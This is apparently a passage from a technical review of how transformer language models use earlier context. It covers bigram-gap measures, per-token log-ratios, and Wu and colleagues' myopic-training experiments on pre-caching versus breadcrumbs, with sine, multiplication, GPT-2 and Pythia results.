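When units are very small, the context may also not show where symbols begin and end. Fesharaki and colleagues give the example of four symbols written as 00, 01, 10 and 11. If a model receives only the last three bits, 101, the next bit could start a new symbol or finish the current one, and the two cases may need different predictions. They prove that this ambiguity can raise the lowest achievable loss even when the window is long enough to cover the relevant symbols. A bigram baseline on bytes uses only one byte of context, which often doesn't determine the position in a word, so its gap should be much larger than that of a baseline on tokens.

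### Genre, window length and training

The gap varies by genre because text before the previous token helps prediction more in some kinds of writing than in others. In computer code, a variable name is likely to recur many lines later, often after a bracket that doesn't indicate which name comes next. In a table of standard abbreviations, the previous token may be nearly enough to predict the next one.

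Mixing genres can create a gap that neither genre has alone. Suppose that half the texts in a collection repeat the last symbol with probability 0.9, and the other half switch to the opposite symbol with probability 0.9. A bigram model trained on either half alone has a gap of zero on that half. Across the whole collection, repeats and switches are equally likely, so the bigram baseline's loss is 0.693. A full model can identify which half a text comes from after a few symbols, and then predict almost as well as a model trained only on that half. For texts of 64 symbols, the gap of an ideal full model is between 0.357 and 0.368. Similarly, in a multilingual corpus, a full model can tell from the earlier text whether "die" is an English verb or a German article, so the gap includes the reduction in loss from knowing the language.

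Window length limits how much earlier text the full model can use. For the source that repeats the symbol 50 steps back, a window of 32 symbols never includes the useful symbol, so the gap is zero. With 64 symbols, the useful symbol is available for only 14 of the 63 predictions after the first symbol, and the average gap is 0.082. With 1,024, the average gap is 0.350. Overlapping the windows and scoring only the later tokens in each reduces this effect, because every scored token then has a fairly long context. Reporting the gap at each position shows whether it is still growing at the end of the window.

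An undertrained baseline raises the gap through D_B, and large vocabularies make undertraining more likely. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) gives the approximate extra loss from estimating K token frequencies from n tokens as (K − 1)/(2n) × ln n. Wu and colleagues had at most 294 million tokens. With that many tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, the formula gives about 0.002 nats. A full bigram table has about 50,257 times as many probabilities to estimate, which raises the result to more than 80 nats, although uniform guessing has a loss of only 10.8 nats. The approximation clearly fails for a table that large, so it can't be used to estimate D_B for a real baseline.

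A larger vocabulary therefore has two opposing effects on the gap. It narrows the gap by putting more of the context into the last token, and widens it by making the baseline harder to train. Rajaraman and colleagues prove for one kind of tokenizer that even token frequencies take more data to learn as the vocabulary grows. If the gap changes after a change of tokenizer, either effect could be the cause.

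Testing on text unlike the training data raises both D_B and D_F. The full model of Wu and colleagues, trained on MS MARCO, had a cross-entropy of 3.28 nats on that dataset and 4.67 on a sample from PG-19, a collection of old books. The increase may come partly from this mismatch and partly from the books being harder to predict. Wu and colleagues give no bigram loss for the books, so it is unknown whether the gap grew or shrank. Either is possible because common pairs such as "of the" are similar in most genres, which limits the rise in the bigram model's loss, but a full model can adapt by using names and phrases from earlier in the passage.

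### Per-token log-ratios

An average gap can come from a small advantage on every token or a very large one on a few. The log-ratio for a single prediction separates these cases:

r_t = ln [q_F(x_(t+1) | x_1, …, x_t) / q_B(x_(t+1) | x_t)]

Here q_F is the full model's probability for the token that actually came next, and q_B is the baseline's. The average of r_t over a text is the bigram gap on that text.

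The next table gives invented probabilities for the end of a story about a beekeeper named Marta: "and then she gave the jar back to Marta."

| Last token | Next token | Baseline | Full model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | then | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| then | she | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| she | gave | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| gave | the | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.22 |
| the | jar | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 3.69 |
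| jar | back | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| back | to | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| to | Marta | 0.0001 | 0.30 | 8.01 |
| Marta | full stop | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The gap is 1.50 nats per token, but the median log-ratio is 0.41. "Jar" and "Marta" account for 87% of the total. A model that gave every token about 4.5 times the baseline's probability would have the same gap but would use context very differently.

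*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes pointwise V-information, the corresponding measure of usable information for single cases, and interprets a negative value to mean that the model would do better by ignoring its input. A model can get a negative value without making a mistake. In the source that repeats the symbol two steps back, perfect models have a log-ratio of 0.59 when the symbol repeats and −1.61 when it doesn't. The earlier text is misleading in the second case, but relying on it is still correct, since the log-ratio averages 0.368.

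The largest log-ratios are worth checking because they depend on the baseline's smallest probabilities, which are the hardest to estimate. If the baseline had given "Marta" a probability of 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, the log-ratio for that token would have risen by 2.30 and the gap for the whole passage by 0.26 nats, even though the full model's predictions would have been the same.

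## Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and myopic training

The bigram gap measures how much a full model gains from the text before the previous token, but it doesn't explain why earlier hidden states contain anything useful for later predictions. Training may have shaped the hidden state at position 10 partly to improve the prediction at position 30. Alternatively, that hidden state may contain only information that helps the prediction at position 10, and the same information happens to help at position 30. Wu and colleagues devised myopic training to distinguish between these two explanations.

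### Predicting tokens further ahead

The question arose from evidence that a hidden state can predict more than the next token. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer language model. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts "New" and then "York". The paper tested whether the hidden state at "in" already contains enough information to predict "York".

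Their best method inserts that single hidden state into a second run of the same model. The only other input to this run is a short artificial prompt, optimised to extract the information from the hidden state. The method matched GPT-J's own prediction for the token after the next one in more than 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline counted from 900,000 documents. Hidden states from the middle layers worked best for this token, whereas the last layer worked best for the next token.

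In the runs that gave the 48% figure, the second run receives the token in between ("New" in the example) as well as the hidden state, and that token is good evidence for "York" by itself. Linear models that received only the hidden state reached about 25% at layer 14, where the best method peaked. Pal and colleagues also tested only at places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favours predictable passages. Accuracy was 95% where the model was at least 90% confident of its next token and 26% where its confidence was below 30%. Multi-token names were no easier to predict than other text, so the result isn't limited to phrases like "New York".

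Later studies found that this foresight is short in most text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a hidden state, on models from three recent families. On general text, the probes became less accurate with each token further ahead, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than a unigram model. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) covers written step-by-step reasoning. A probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two steps, but longer foresight appeared only in tasks with regular patterns. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), token probes clearly beat random guessing only for the next token.

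A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. As Ma and Rui point out, a position can collect information through attention without any later computation using it. A probe also can't show why the information is there. To give "New" a high probability, GPT-J has to represent the answer as New York, and that same feature makes "York" predictable. The model need not have prepared for the second token in this example.

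### Two explanations

In the sentence "The train leaves at 9:40 and takes 35 minutes, so it arrives at 10:15", a model may work out at "train" that the text is about a journey, because this helps it predict the next word, "leaves". The same feature later helps it predict "arrives". A feature like this, computed for the present prediction but also useful for a later one, is a breadcrumb.

At "minutes", the model has all the numbers it needs to work out the arrival time, 10:15, but the next token is a comma, and knowing the arrival time doesn't help predict it. The model is pre-caching if training has led it to do the sum there anyway because the answer will help predict a later token.

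The model could also leave the sum until it reaches the second "at". But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a GPT-2 model that starts the sum there has twelve layers in which to find the two numbers, add them and choose a token. If an earlier position has already done the addition, the last one only has to fetch the result.

Wu and colleagues describe pre-caching as "deliberate" computation for the future (the quotation marks are theirs). The pre-caching and breadcrumbs hypotheses differ in where the training signal for a feature comes from, which is the loss at later positions for pre-caching and the loss at the feature's own position for breadcrumbs.

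### The gradient as a sum over pairs of positions

Training lowers the loss by repeatedly making small changes to the parameters in a direction given by the gradient. A transformer uses the same parameters θ at every position. To separate the positions' contributions to the gradient, suppose each position has its own copy of the parameters, θ_1 to θ_n, and all the copies are equal.

Let ℓ_j be the loss at position j, which is −ln p(x_(j+1) | x_1, …, x_j). Causal attention means that ℓ_j depends only on the copies θ_1 to θ_j. The total loss ℓ is the sum of all the ℓ_j, and by the chain rule its gradient is the sum of the gradients for the separate copies:

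∇_θ ℓ = Σ_i Σ_(j≥i) ∇_(θ_i) ℓ_j

In this section, i is the position where a computation takes place and j is the position whose prediction is scored. Each term gives the effect on the loss at j of a small change to the computation at i alone. With four positions, the terms form a triangle:

| | Loss at 1 | Loss at 2 | Loss at 3 | Loss at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at 1 | present | later | later | later |
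| Computation at 2 | 0 | present | later | later |
| Computation at 3 | 0 | 0 | present | later |
| Computation at 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | present |

The diagonal terms, with i = j, train each position to make its own prediction. The off-diagonal terms, with i < j, train it to help later predictions. These terms are the training signal for pre-caching. In the train example, the diagonal term for "minutes" trains only the prediction of the comma that follows. The off-diagonal term linking the computation at "minutes" to the loss at the second "at" can favour working out 10:15 early.

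Wu and colleagues measured the diagonal and off-diagonal terms at successive stages in the training of Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters. The sum of the diagonal terms was consistently larger, even though a passage of 64 tokens has only 64 of them and 2,016 off-diagonal ones. This shows that the diagonal terms have more influence on each update, but not how much higher the model's loss would be without the off-diagonal terms.

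### How myopic training removes the signal

Myopic training keeps the diagonal terms and drops the rest. Positions are connected only through attention, so it is enough to block the gradient there. In every layer, the procedure for position j is as follows:

1. Copy the hidden states of all earlier positions and detach the copies, which means that the software treats them as constants when it computes gradients.
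2. Multiply the copies by the key and value matrices, W_K and W_V.
3. Let position j attend to these keys and values, and to its own key and value, which come from its ordinary hidden state.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss at j. It reaches the parameters used at j, including W_K and W_V, but stops at the copies.

The attention formula with substitute keys and values does this for all positions at once. Detaching a hidden state doesn't change its numerical value, so the myopic and full models make identical predictions if they have the same parameters. They differ only in how training updates those parameters.

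A myopic model can still learn to use the past, because the present loss trains both W_K and W_V. For example, the model can learn to attend to an earlier departure time when predicting an arrival time. But it receives no signal to make the earlier hidden states more useful.

Where the gradient stops therefore matters. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe the stop as coming after the keys and values, whereas the appendix of Wu and colleagues puts it before them. If it came after, W_K and W_V would learn only from each position's attention to itself. The myopic model would then be poor at using the past as well as unprepared for the future, and comparing it with the full model would not separate the effects of these two weaknesses.

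The three models in the comparison differ in two respects:

| Model | Can use earlier hidden states | Trains earlier hidden states to help later predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | yes | yes |
| Myopic model | yes | no |
| Transformer bigram | no | no |

The myopic model's loss should fall between those of the full model and the transformer bigram. Its best possible loss can't be lower than the full model's, because the full model could use the same parameters. It should also do at least as well as the transformer bigram, since it could learn to ignore earlier positions.

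Myopic training leaves some features that are useless at their own position, because all positions share their parameters. A computation that helps the present prediction at some positions may also run at others, where it helps only later predictions. Rofin and colleagues treat this as a third source of training signal. Such features count as breadcrumbs in a comparison between full and myopic models.

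### The myopia gap, the bonus and the cost

A model is myopic, in the formal definition, if its parameters are the best possible ones for the present prediction when the same parameters have produced the past. In symbols, the parameters θ̃ are myopic if θ = θ̃ minimises

Σ_i ℓ_i(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

where the last argument belongs to the position that makes the prediction and the others belong to earlier positions. Minimising Σ_i ℓ_i(θ, …, θ) instead would be ordinary training, because θ would also be free to change the past.

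The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss a full model can reach, so it can't be negative. Researchers estimate it by training one model of each kind and subtracting their losses.

Wu and colleagues split the gap into two parts. A myopic model gets a bonus because it can use all its computation for the present prediction, and a penalty at later positions because earlier positions computed nothing in advance for them. The gap is the penalty minus the bonus. (Their paper calls the penalty a "malus" and gives the bonus a negative sign.) The next table shows four possible cases, with invented losses for one position and for all the positions after it.

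| Effect of preparing for later tokens | Full model: present, later | Myopic model: present, later | Bonus | Cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed, since one feature serves both | 1.0, 2.0 | 1.0, 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Displaces a useful feature | 1.3, 2.0 | 1.0, 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Displaces a very useful feature | 1.9, 2.0 | 1.0, 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Uses spare capacity | 1.0, 2.0 | 1.0, 2.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

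In the third case, the full model pre-caches heavily even though the gap is small. It gives up 0.9 at the present position to save 1.0 later, a net benefit of only 0.1. A small gap therefore shows that a model could do almost as well without pre-caching, but not how much a particular full model pre-caches.

In the last case, preparation doesn't make the present prediction worse, so parameters that prepare and parameters that don't both count as myopic. The definition uses the myopic solution with the lowest total loss, which gives a gap of zero. But myopic training doesn't favor that solution over the others, so a comparison of trained models would probably show a gap close to 0.6.

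Measuring the bonus directly would take a separate full training run for every position. Wu and colleagues instead use the local myopia bonus, which is how much the current predictions could improve if what the full model computed at earlier positions stayed fixed. They freeze the full model and train a second model with the same architecture. The second model makes the predictions, but everything it receives from earlier positions comes from the frozen model. Its loss should be lower than the full model's because later positions don't use its hidden states. The difference between the two losses is the estimate of the local bonus.

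In the table's third case, the local bonus would be 0.9, revealing pre-caching that the small gap hides. In the last case it would be zero, even though the full model does prepare for later tokens. The local bonus therefore measures how much this preparation lowers accuracy on the current prediction, and it misses preparation that doesn't lower it. The published estimate may also be slightly low. According to the appendix, the frozen model supplies the keys and values, so the second model can adapt its queries but not how it encodes earlier tokens.

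Other evidence suggests that the two uses of a hidden state do compete. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) split the gradient into the same diagonal and off-diagonal parts. They then built a transformer that processes two positions for every token, one to make the prediction and the other to produce the keys and values that remain available to all later positions. At five sizes from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, its loss was 0.042 to 0.068 nats lower than a standard transformer's. A control with two positions per token but no separation of roles lowered the loss by 0.021 to 0.048 nats, so much of the improvement came from the extra computation. The separation itself lowered the loss by about 0.02 nats at every size. This small gain implies that a standard transformer loses some accuracy by using one hidden state for both purposes.

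### When myopic training converges

Ordinary gradient descent lowers one fixed function. In myopic training, the function changes with each update, because new parameters also change the computation at earlier positions, on which the next update depends. It therefore isn't obvious that the parameters ever converge.

Wu and colleagues prove that they do under three conditions. Write f(u, v) for the total loss when the parameters u produce the past and v make the present predictions. Myopic training follows the gradient in v only, and then sets u equal to the new v. For some step size, it converges to a myopic solution if f has these properties:

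- **Strong convexity.** f curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum.
- **Smoothness.** The gradient of f never changes faster than a fixed rate, so a small enough step doesn't overshoot.
- **Forward bias.** The loss depends more on the present parameters than on the past ones. Precisely, the matrix of second derivatives in v plus the matrix of mixed derivatives in u and v must be positive definite, with a bounded ratio between its largest and smallest eigenvalues.

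The proof shows that under these conditions each update brings any two sets of parameters closer together, so repeated updates converge to a single point. The gradient in v is zero there, so by strong convexity v is the best choice for the present.

The function f(u, v) = 2.5u² − 2uv + 0.5v² shows why forward bias is necessary. It is smooth and strongly convex, with its minimum at zero. Its derivative in v is v − 2u, which equals −v when u = v. A gradient descent step of size η therefore changes v to (1 + η)v, so every update moves the parameters further from zero. If the middle term is −0.5uv instead, the derivative at u = v is 0.5v, and v shrinks towards zero.

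Forward bias is plausible for a transformer, since the past affects a prediction only through attention, while the present parameters act through both attention and the feedforward steps. But the loss of a real transformer is never strongly convex. A strongly convex loss has a unique minimum, and swapping two units in a feedforward step, together with their connections, gives different parameters with the same loss. The theorem therefore makes it reasonable to expect myopic training to work as intended, but doesn't guarantee that a trained network has reached a myopic solution.

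### The sine task

Wu and colleagues built a task that a small transformer can hardly solve without pre-caching, to check that their method detects pre-caching where it certainly occurs. If it didn't, a small myopia gap in language would be weak evidence that language models do little pre-caching.

Each sequence has 64 positions. At position n the model receives a random number x_n from a standard normal distribution and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

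y_n = z_n × [sin(10x_(n−1)) + … + sin(10x_(n−10))] + (1 − z_n) × x_n

The model only has to copy the present number when the switch is 0, but when it is 1, the model has to add up sin(10x) over the ten numbers before it. The sum leaves out sin(10x_n), so this value can be useful only at the ten positions after n. If the sum had included it, the loss at position n would have trained the model to compute it, and later positions could have used it as a breadcrumb.

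The transformers had two layers and hidden states of 128 numbers, which allowed two main strategies. With pre-caching, the first layer computes the sine of the number at each position, and attention in the second layer adds up the ten results. Without pre-caching, the second layer has to collect the ten raw numbers and then compute a function of all ten in a single feedforward step, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

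Wu and colleagues trained a full model and a myopic model on 30 million sequences for each of four values of p. They measured the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and divided it by p because only a fraction p of positions require the sum. The second column below gives (1 − p)^10, the probability that none of the next ten positions needs the sine of x_n.

| p | Sine never needed | Full model's loss | Myopic model's loss |
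|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26. The myopic model did no better than that at p = 1 and only slightly better at other values of p, while the full model almost solved the task. Even at p = 0.01, where nine out of ten sines are never needed, the full model's loss was less than a tenth of the myopic model's. The full model had its highest loss at this setting, perhaps because only one position in a hundred trained it on the sum.

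Probes confirmed that the full model used the first strategy. A linear probe can't compute sin(10x_n) from x_n, because their correlation is below 10⁻²⁰. Before the first layer, the hidden state contained x_n but not sin(10x_n). After the first layer it contained sin(10x_n) but none of the earlier sines, and after the second it contained those as well. The ten earlier sines lay along the same direction in the hidden state, as they would if the model had stored their sum. The myopic model's hidden states suggested that it used a crude version of the second strategy.

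### Multiplication and padding

The sine task is artificial, so Wu and colleagues also tested multiplication. They trained a GPT-2 small model from scratch on 10 million examples with factors of up to eight digits. They made each digit a separate token, wrote each number with its ones digit first, and filled unused places with zeros. In a three-digit version of this format, 24 × 13 = 312 becomes "4 2 0 × 3 1 0 = 2 1 3 0 0 0".

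The digits of the factors are random, so multiplying them early helps only with the answer, not with predicting the next input digit. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. When the first factor had at most three digits, both models were nearly perfect, so short products need little or no preparation. With four digits in the first factor and eight in the second, the full model was right in 99% of cases and the myopic model in 26%. With seven and four digits, the figures were 96% and 60%. Both models failed on the largest products, so the difference disappeared again. A myopia gap can therefore be small either because a task is too easy to need preparation or because it is too hard for both models.

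Another experiment tested whether the full model uses the padding zeros for computation. The factors had at most five digits, and Wu and colleagues padded them with zeros to either five or ten digits. The extra zeros contain no information, but each one gives the model another position to process earlier digits. Predicting another zero takes almost no computation, so a full model can use these positions to prepare the answer, but myopic training does not reward this.

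The full model became more accurate with the longer padding and multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time. The myopic model's accuracy on the same problems fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to the longer input, which makes it harder for attention to find the relevant digits. The full model had the same longer input, so the benefit of the extra positions must have outweighed this difficulty.

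## The GPT-2 comparison and what it shows

To compare full and myopic training on ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained four models: a full model, a myopic model, a local myopic model and the transformer bigram. They trained all four from scratch on the same 64-token MS MARCO passages, using the GPT-2 small architecture. The table gives each model's cross-entropy on validation text, and the cross-entropy of a uniform guess over the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

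| Model | Cross-entropy | Perplexity | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 10.82 | 50,257 | |
| Transformer bigram | 5.33 | 206 | 5.49 |
| Myopic model | 3.40 | 30 | 1.93 |
| Full model | 3.28 | 27 | 0.12 |
| Local myopic model | 3.26 | 26 | 0.02 |

The full model improves on a uniform guess by 7.54 nats. The transformer bigram, which uses only the previous token, achieves 5.49 of those nats, or 73%. Part of the bigram's gain comes from how common each token is, but Wu and colleagues trained no unigram model, so the size of that part is unknown. The other 2.05 nats come from the text before the previous token.

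### The pre-caching share

The bigram gap is 5.33 − 3.28 = 2.05 nats, and the myopia gap is 3.40 − 3.28 = 0.12 nats. Dividing the myopia gap by the bigram gap gives a pre-caching share of about 6%. The myopic model therefore keeps about 94% of the full model's gain from context, although nothing in its training rewarded earlier positions for helping later ones. Wu and colleagues report the losses and the myopia gap but not this percentage. They round each loss to two decimals, so the myopia gap could be from 0.11 to 0.13 nats, and the share from 5.4% to 6.3%.

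The 0.12-nat gap means that the full model gives the actual next token about 13% more probability than the myopic model does, as a geometric mean over tokens. Judging whether that is a large part of the benefit of context requires a baseline that measures the whole benefit. If the transformer bigram had reached 3.50 nats, the full model would have gained only 0.22 nats from the earlier text, and the same myopia gap would have been more than half of that gain.

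A myopic loss near 5.33 would have been strong evidence for pre-caching. It would have meant that features computed for the present prediction are almost useless later, so nearly all of the full model's gain from context depends on preparation. The results on the sine task are close to this. A model that receives only the present number and switch can't get a loss below 1.26 on that task, and the myopic model scored between 0.97 and 1.26. The same calculation gives a pre-caching share of 77% to 100%, depending on how often the task requires the sum.

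The myopia gap could be small even with heavy pre-caching, if pre-caching reduces accuracy on present tokens almost as much as it improves accuracy on later ones. This looks unlikely here, because the local myopic model, which receives its earlier hidden states from the frozen full model, had a loss only 0.02 nats lower than the full model's. However, this test doesn't detect preparation that uses spare capacity.

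A share of 6% can still matter in practice. Sun and Iyyer (2021), in *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, replaced a transformer's first attention layer with a simpler one and lowered its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 25.0 to 24.1. This improvement of 0.037 nats is less than a third of the myopia gap of 0.12 nats. In the Polish models of *Wieszcz-XIX*, using 7.4 times as many parameters lowered the loss by about 0.43 nats. At that rate, closing the myopia gap would take about 75% more parameters, though this is only a rough estimate because the corpora differ.

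### Position in the passage

Wu and colleagues also measured how the myopia gap changes over the 64 positions. They used a 100,000-token sample of old books from PG-19, long enough for a sliding window to place many different tokens at each position, which reduces noise. Overall, the gap was 0.10 (a loss of 4.67 for the full model and 4.77 for the myopic model), close to the figure on MS MARCO.

The myopic model did slightly better at the start of the window but soon did worse as the earlier text grew longer. Since the gap is negative at the first few positions and averages 0.10, it must exceed 0.10 at some later positions. The average over 64 positions therefore understates how much pre-caching helps once the model has a reasonable amount of text to draw on.

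The pre-caching share doesn't necessarily rise along the passage. The bigram gap also starts near zero, because neither model has any earlier text at position 1, and it should grow as context accumulates. Wu and colleagues give the bigram loss only as an average on MS MARCO. A bigram loss for each position would show whether the myopia gap grows faster than the total gain from context.

### Larger models

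GPT-2 small might do little pre-caching because it has little capacity to spare. Wu and colleagues tested this with eight models from the Pythia family, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used both full and myopic training on each model, with the same 10 million sequences of 64 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of varied text. From 70 million parameters upward, the myopia gap grew with model size. They conclude that small models mostly leave breadcrumbs but pre-caching becomes more important with scale.

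Unlike the GPT-2 experiment, these runs started from the published Pythia models, which had already had ordinary training, because 10 million sequences are too few to train the larger models from scratch. The myopic versions therefore began with whatever pre-caching the original training had produced. Myopic training stops rewarding pre-caching but doesn't specifically remove it, so some probably survived and made the gap smaller than it would have been from a random start.

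The training settings also changed with size. The models with up to 160 million parameters used batches of 512 sequences, while the largest used batches of 64, so one pass through the data took about 19,500 updates for the small models and 156,000 for the largest. More updates give a model more opportunity to lose inherited features that training no longer rewards, which could widen the gap even if the original models all pre-cached the same amount. The larger models also had lower learning rates, which has the opposite effect. The learning rate fell by more than two thirds between the 31-million and 70-million models, where the steady growth begins. From 70 million parameters upward, only two pairs of neighbouring sizes had matching settings: 70 and 160 million, and 1 and 1.4 billion. These pairs provide the cleanest comparisons, but two pairs are weak evidence of a trend.

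Wu and colleagues did not train a transformer bigram for the Pythia models, so their pre-caching shares are unknown. The share could stay constant while the myopia gap grows, because larger models also gain more from context. If the best bigram loss is 5.3 at every size and the full model's loss falls from 3.3 to 2.5 as it grows, the bigram gap rises from 2.0 to 2.8, and the myopia gap would have to grow by 40% to keep the same share. Adding a bigram baseline would take fairly little compute, since one well-trained bigram model could serve for all sizes that use the same tokenizer and test text.

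### Old words and old computation

The 94% figure combines two kinds of gain from context, so it doesn't show that breadcrumbs account for nearly all of that gain. The transformer bigram has no access to earlier tokens or to the features a model computes at their positions, while the myopic model has access to both. Some of the myopic model's 1.93-nat advantage comes from reusing features computed for predictions at earlier positions, which is what the breadcrumbs hypothesis is about. The rest comes from information about which tokens came earlier, which requires no computation at those positions.

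A myopic loss near 5.33 was therefore never very likely. In the first layer, the hidden state at each position encodes only the token and its position. Even a model whose earlier positions compute nothing useful can therefore attend to "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet" and give "are" a higher probability. A loss near 5.33 would have suggested a training fault as much as a need for pre-caching.

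An intermediate baseline could separate the two gains. It would let every layer attend to earlier tokens, but only to their initial embeddings, meaning the vectors that enter the first layer. The attention formula of Wu and colleagues already allows this. If e_j is the initial embedding at position j, the substitute key and value in each layer would be

k̃_j = W_K e_j and ṽ_j = W_V e_j

with that layer's own matrices W_K and W_V. The position making the prediction would keep its ordinary hidden state, so it could find one word in the first layer and use it to decide what to look for in the second. But it would have to work out anything else about the earlier text for itself, since it could not reuse the results of other positions. To match myopic training, the embeddings of earlier tokens should also receive no gradient from later losses.

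With this model's loss, we could divide the gain from context into three parts: reading old words, reusing features computed for earlier predictions, and pre-caching. The next table shows the division for three invented values of this loss. The other losses are those Wu and colleagues measured.

| Loss with embeddings only | Reading old words | Reusing features, without pre-caching | Pre-caching | Pre-caching as a share of all reuse |
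|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.50 | 0.83 | 1.10 | 0.12 | 10% |
| 3.80 | 1.53 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 23% |
| 3.52 | 1.81 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 50% |

The pre-caching share is 6% in every row, but the conclusions differ greatly. In the first row, nine tenths of the useful earlier computation is a by-product of predicting the next token, while in the last row, half of it exists only because training rewarded preparation for later tokens. The embeddings-only model could do better than the myopic one, because the myopic model's upper layers read hidden states from which the original word may be harder to recover.

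Wu and colleagues did not train such a model, but Eisner (2024), in *InAttention*, built a similar one to save memory. In his models, every layer takes its queries from the current hidden states and its keys and values from the initial embeddings. He argues that much of the computation at earlier positions soon stops being useful. After "Every", a model may do computation that helps predict "dog", as in "Every dog has its day", but most of it is wasted if the next word is "planet".

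Eisner trained ordinary and embeddings-only models at three sizes, from 235 to 735 million parameters, on web text with windows of 1,024 tokens. The embeddings-only models had higher losses, an increase he describes as small but real. He takes this as a sign that earlier hidden states contain some work towards later tokens. The increase reflects losing both breadcrumbs and pre-caching, so if it is small, most of the gain from context comes from reading earlier words. The increase did not appear to grow with model size, whereas the myopia gap did in the Pythia runs. The two findings are compatible if pre-caching makes up a growing share of a roughly constant amount of reuse, but the experiments differ too much in data and training to establish that.

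The older design that Sun and Iyyer revived reuses even less, because it starts afresh for each prediction. Their network joins the embeddings of the last 15 tokens, adds five weighted averages of the embeddings before those, and passes everything through 16 feedforward layers. On Wikipedia text it reached a perplexity of 31.7, compared with 25.0 for a transformer of the same size, a difference of 0.24 nats. Without the averages, the difference was 0.52 nats. When they left out the averages and limited both kinds of model to fewer than about 20 tokens of context, their network did better than the transformer.

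That last result matters for the GPT-2 experiment because nearly a third of the positions in a 64-token passage have fewer than 20 tokens before them. At those positions, reading old words may be enough to get most of the available gain. However, the network only approximates the intermediate baseline. It can't search the distant text for a particular word, and its accuracy on a test of words that depend on distant context was 0.4%, compared with the transformer's 30.6%.

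Experiments on trained models suggest a larger role for computation at earlier positions. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) froze the hidden states of all earlier tokens at a chosen layer of 32-layer language models, so that every later layer attended to those same states. Three models named capital cities about as accurately as before when the states were frozen about halfway up, but freezing them in the lowest layers reduced accuracy almost to chance. These models therefore depend on several layers of processing at earlier positions, not just on the embeddings.

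The models in the freezing experiment had no chance to adapt to the change. Their upper layers had been trained on processed hidden states but now received something close to raw embeddings. Eisner's models were trained with the restriction from the start and lost little. The freezing experiment measures how much a particular model relies on earlier computation, while the intermediate baseline would measure how much any model of that design needs it. The myopia gap also concerns what the design needs, so Eisner's result is the better guide, even though he tested only one dataset and no myopic model.

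Some useful computations also need more than one step of attention, which makes it harder to separate breadcrumbs from pre-caching. To predict "Dick" after a second "Moby", a model can record at the first "Dick" that the previous token was "Moby". At the second "Moby", it can then find this record and copy the token stored with it. Rofin and colleagues argue that myopic training cannot optimize for such a circuit if its first step is useless for the next prediction at every position. But in ordinary text, knowing the token before "Dick" also helps predict what comes after "Dick". The record is then a breadcrumb, and a myopic model can learn to make it. This may be one reason the myopia gap is small in language and very large in the sine task, where the first step never helps with the present prediction.

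### Short windows, random seeds and rare tokens

A 64-token passage is about 50 English words, while GPT-2 can use up to 1,024 tokens. In a passage that short, a feature can help with at most 63 later predictions, and often far fewer. In a long document, the same feature could help with hundreds, so training may favor preparing for later tokens more strongly. The bigram gap would also grow, because the full model could use more text. The 6% share therefore applies to short passages, and it could be higher or lower for long ones.

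Wu and colleagues report one loss for each model and don't report how much it varies between random seeds. This hardly matters for the bigram gap, which is far larger than any plausible difference between seeds, but it matters more for the myopia gap. If chance changed the myopic model's loss by 0.03 nats in either direction, the share would range from 4% to 7%, and the local myopia bonus of 0.02 nats could disappear. In the TinyStories comparison by Rofin and colleagues, where the myopia gap was much larger, the spread across seeds was 0.02 nats for the myopic models and 0.10 for the full ones. Those models were tiny, so their spread may not apply to GPT-2 small, but it shows that a single pair of runs is weak evidence for a difference of 0.12 nats.

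The Pythia runs make it unlikely that the GPT-2 gap is an accident of one run, because the gap grows across six separately trained pairs from 70 million parameters upward. The PG-19 result doesn't help rule this out because it uses the same two trained models as the GPT-2 comparison. The Pythia runs can't confirm the exact size of the GPT-2 gap.

The transformer bigram was trained on few examples of rare tokens, so its loss may be higher than necessary for a model with one token of context. That would make the share of the gain that the myopic model loses look too small. A bigram loss 0.2 nats lower would raise this share to 6.5%, and one 0.5 nats lower would raise it to only 7.7%. Even if the baseline were badly trained, the myopic model would still keep most of the full model's gain.

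The average may hide a greater need for pre-caching on particular tokens. Another experiment by Sun and Iyyer shows how an average can hide differences between tokens. They limited a transformer's first attention layer to the previous five tokens and tested it on LAMBADA, a collection of stories with a test set of words that are predictable only from the wider context. Perplexity on the validation stories barely changed, from 42.1 to 42.0, but accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on test words that had already appeared repeatedly in the passage, and from 32.3% to 35.0% on names.

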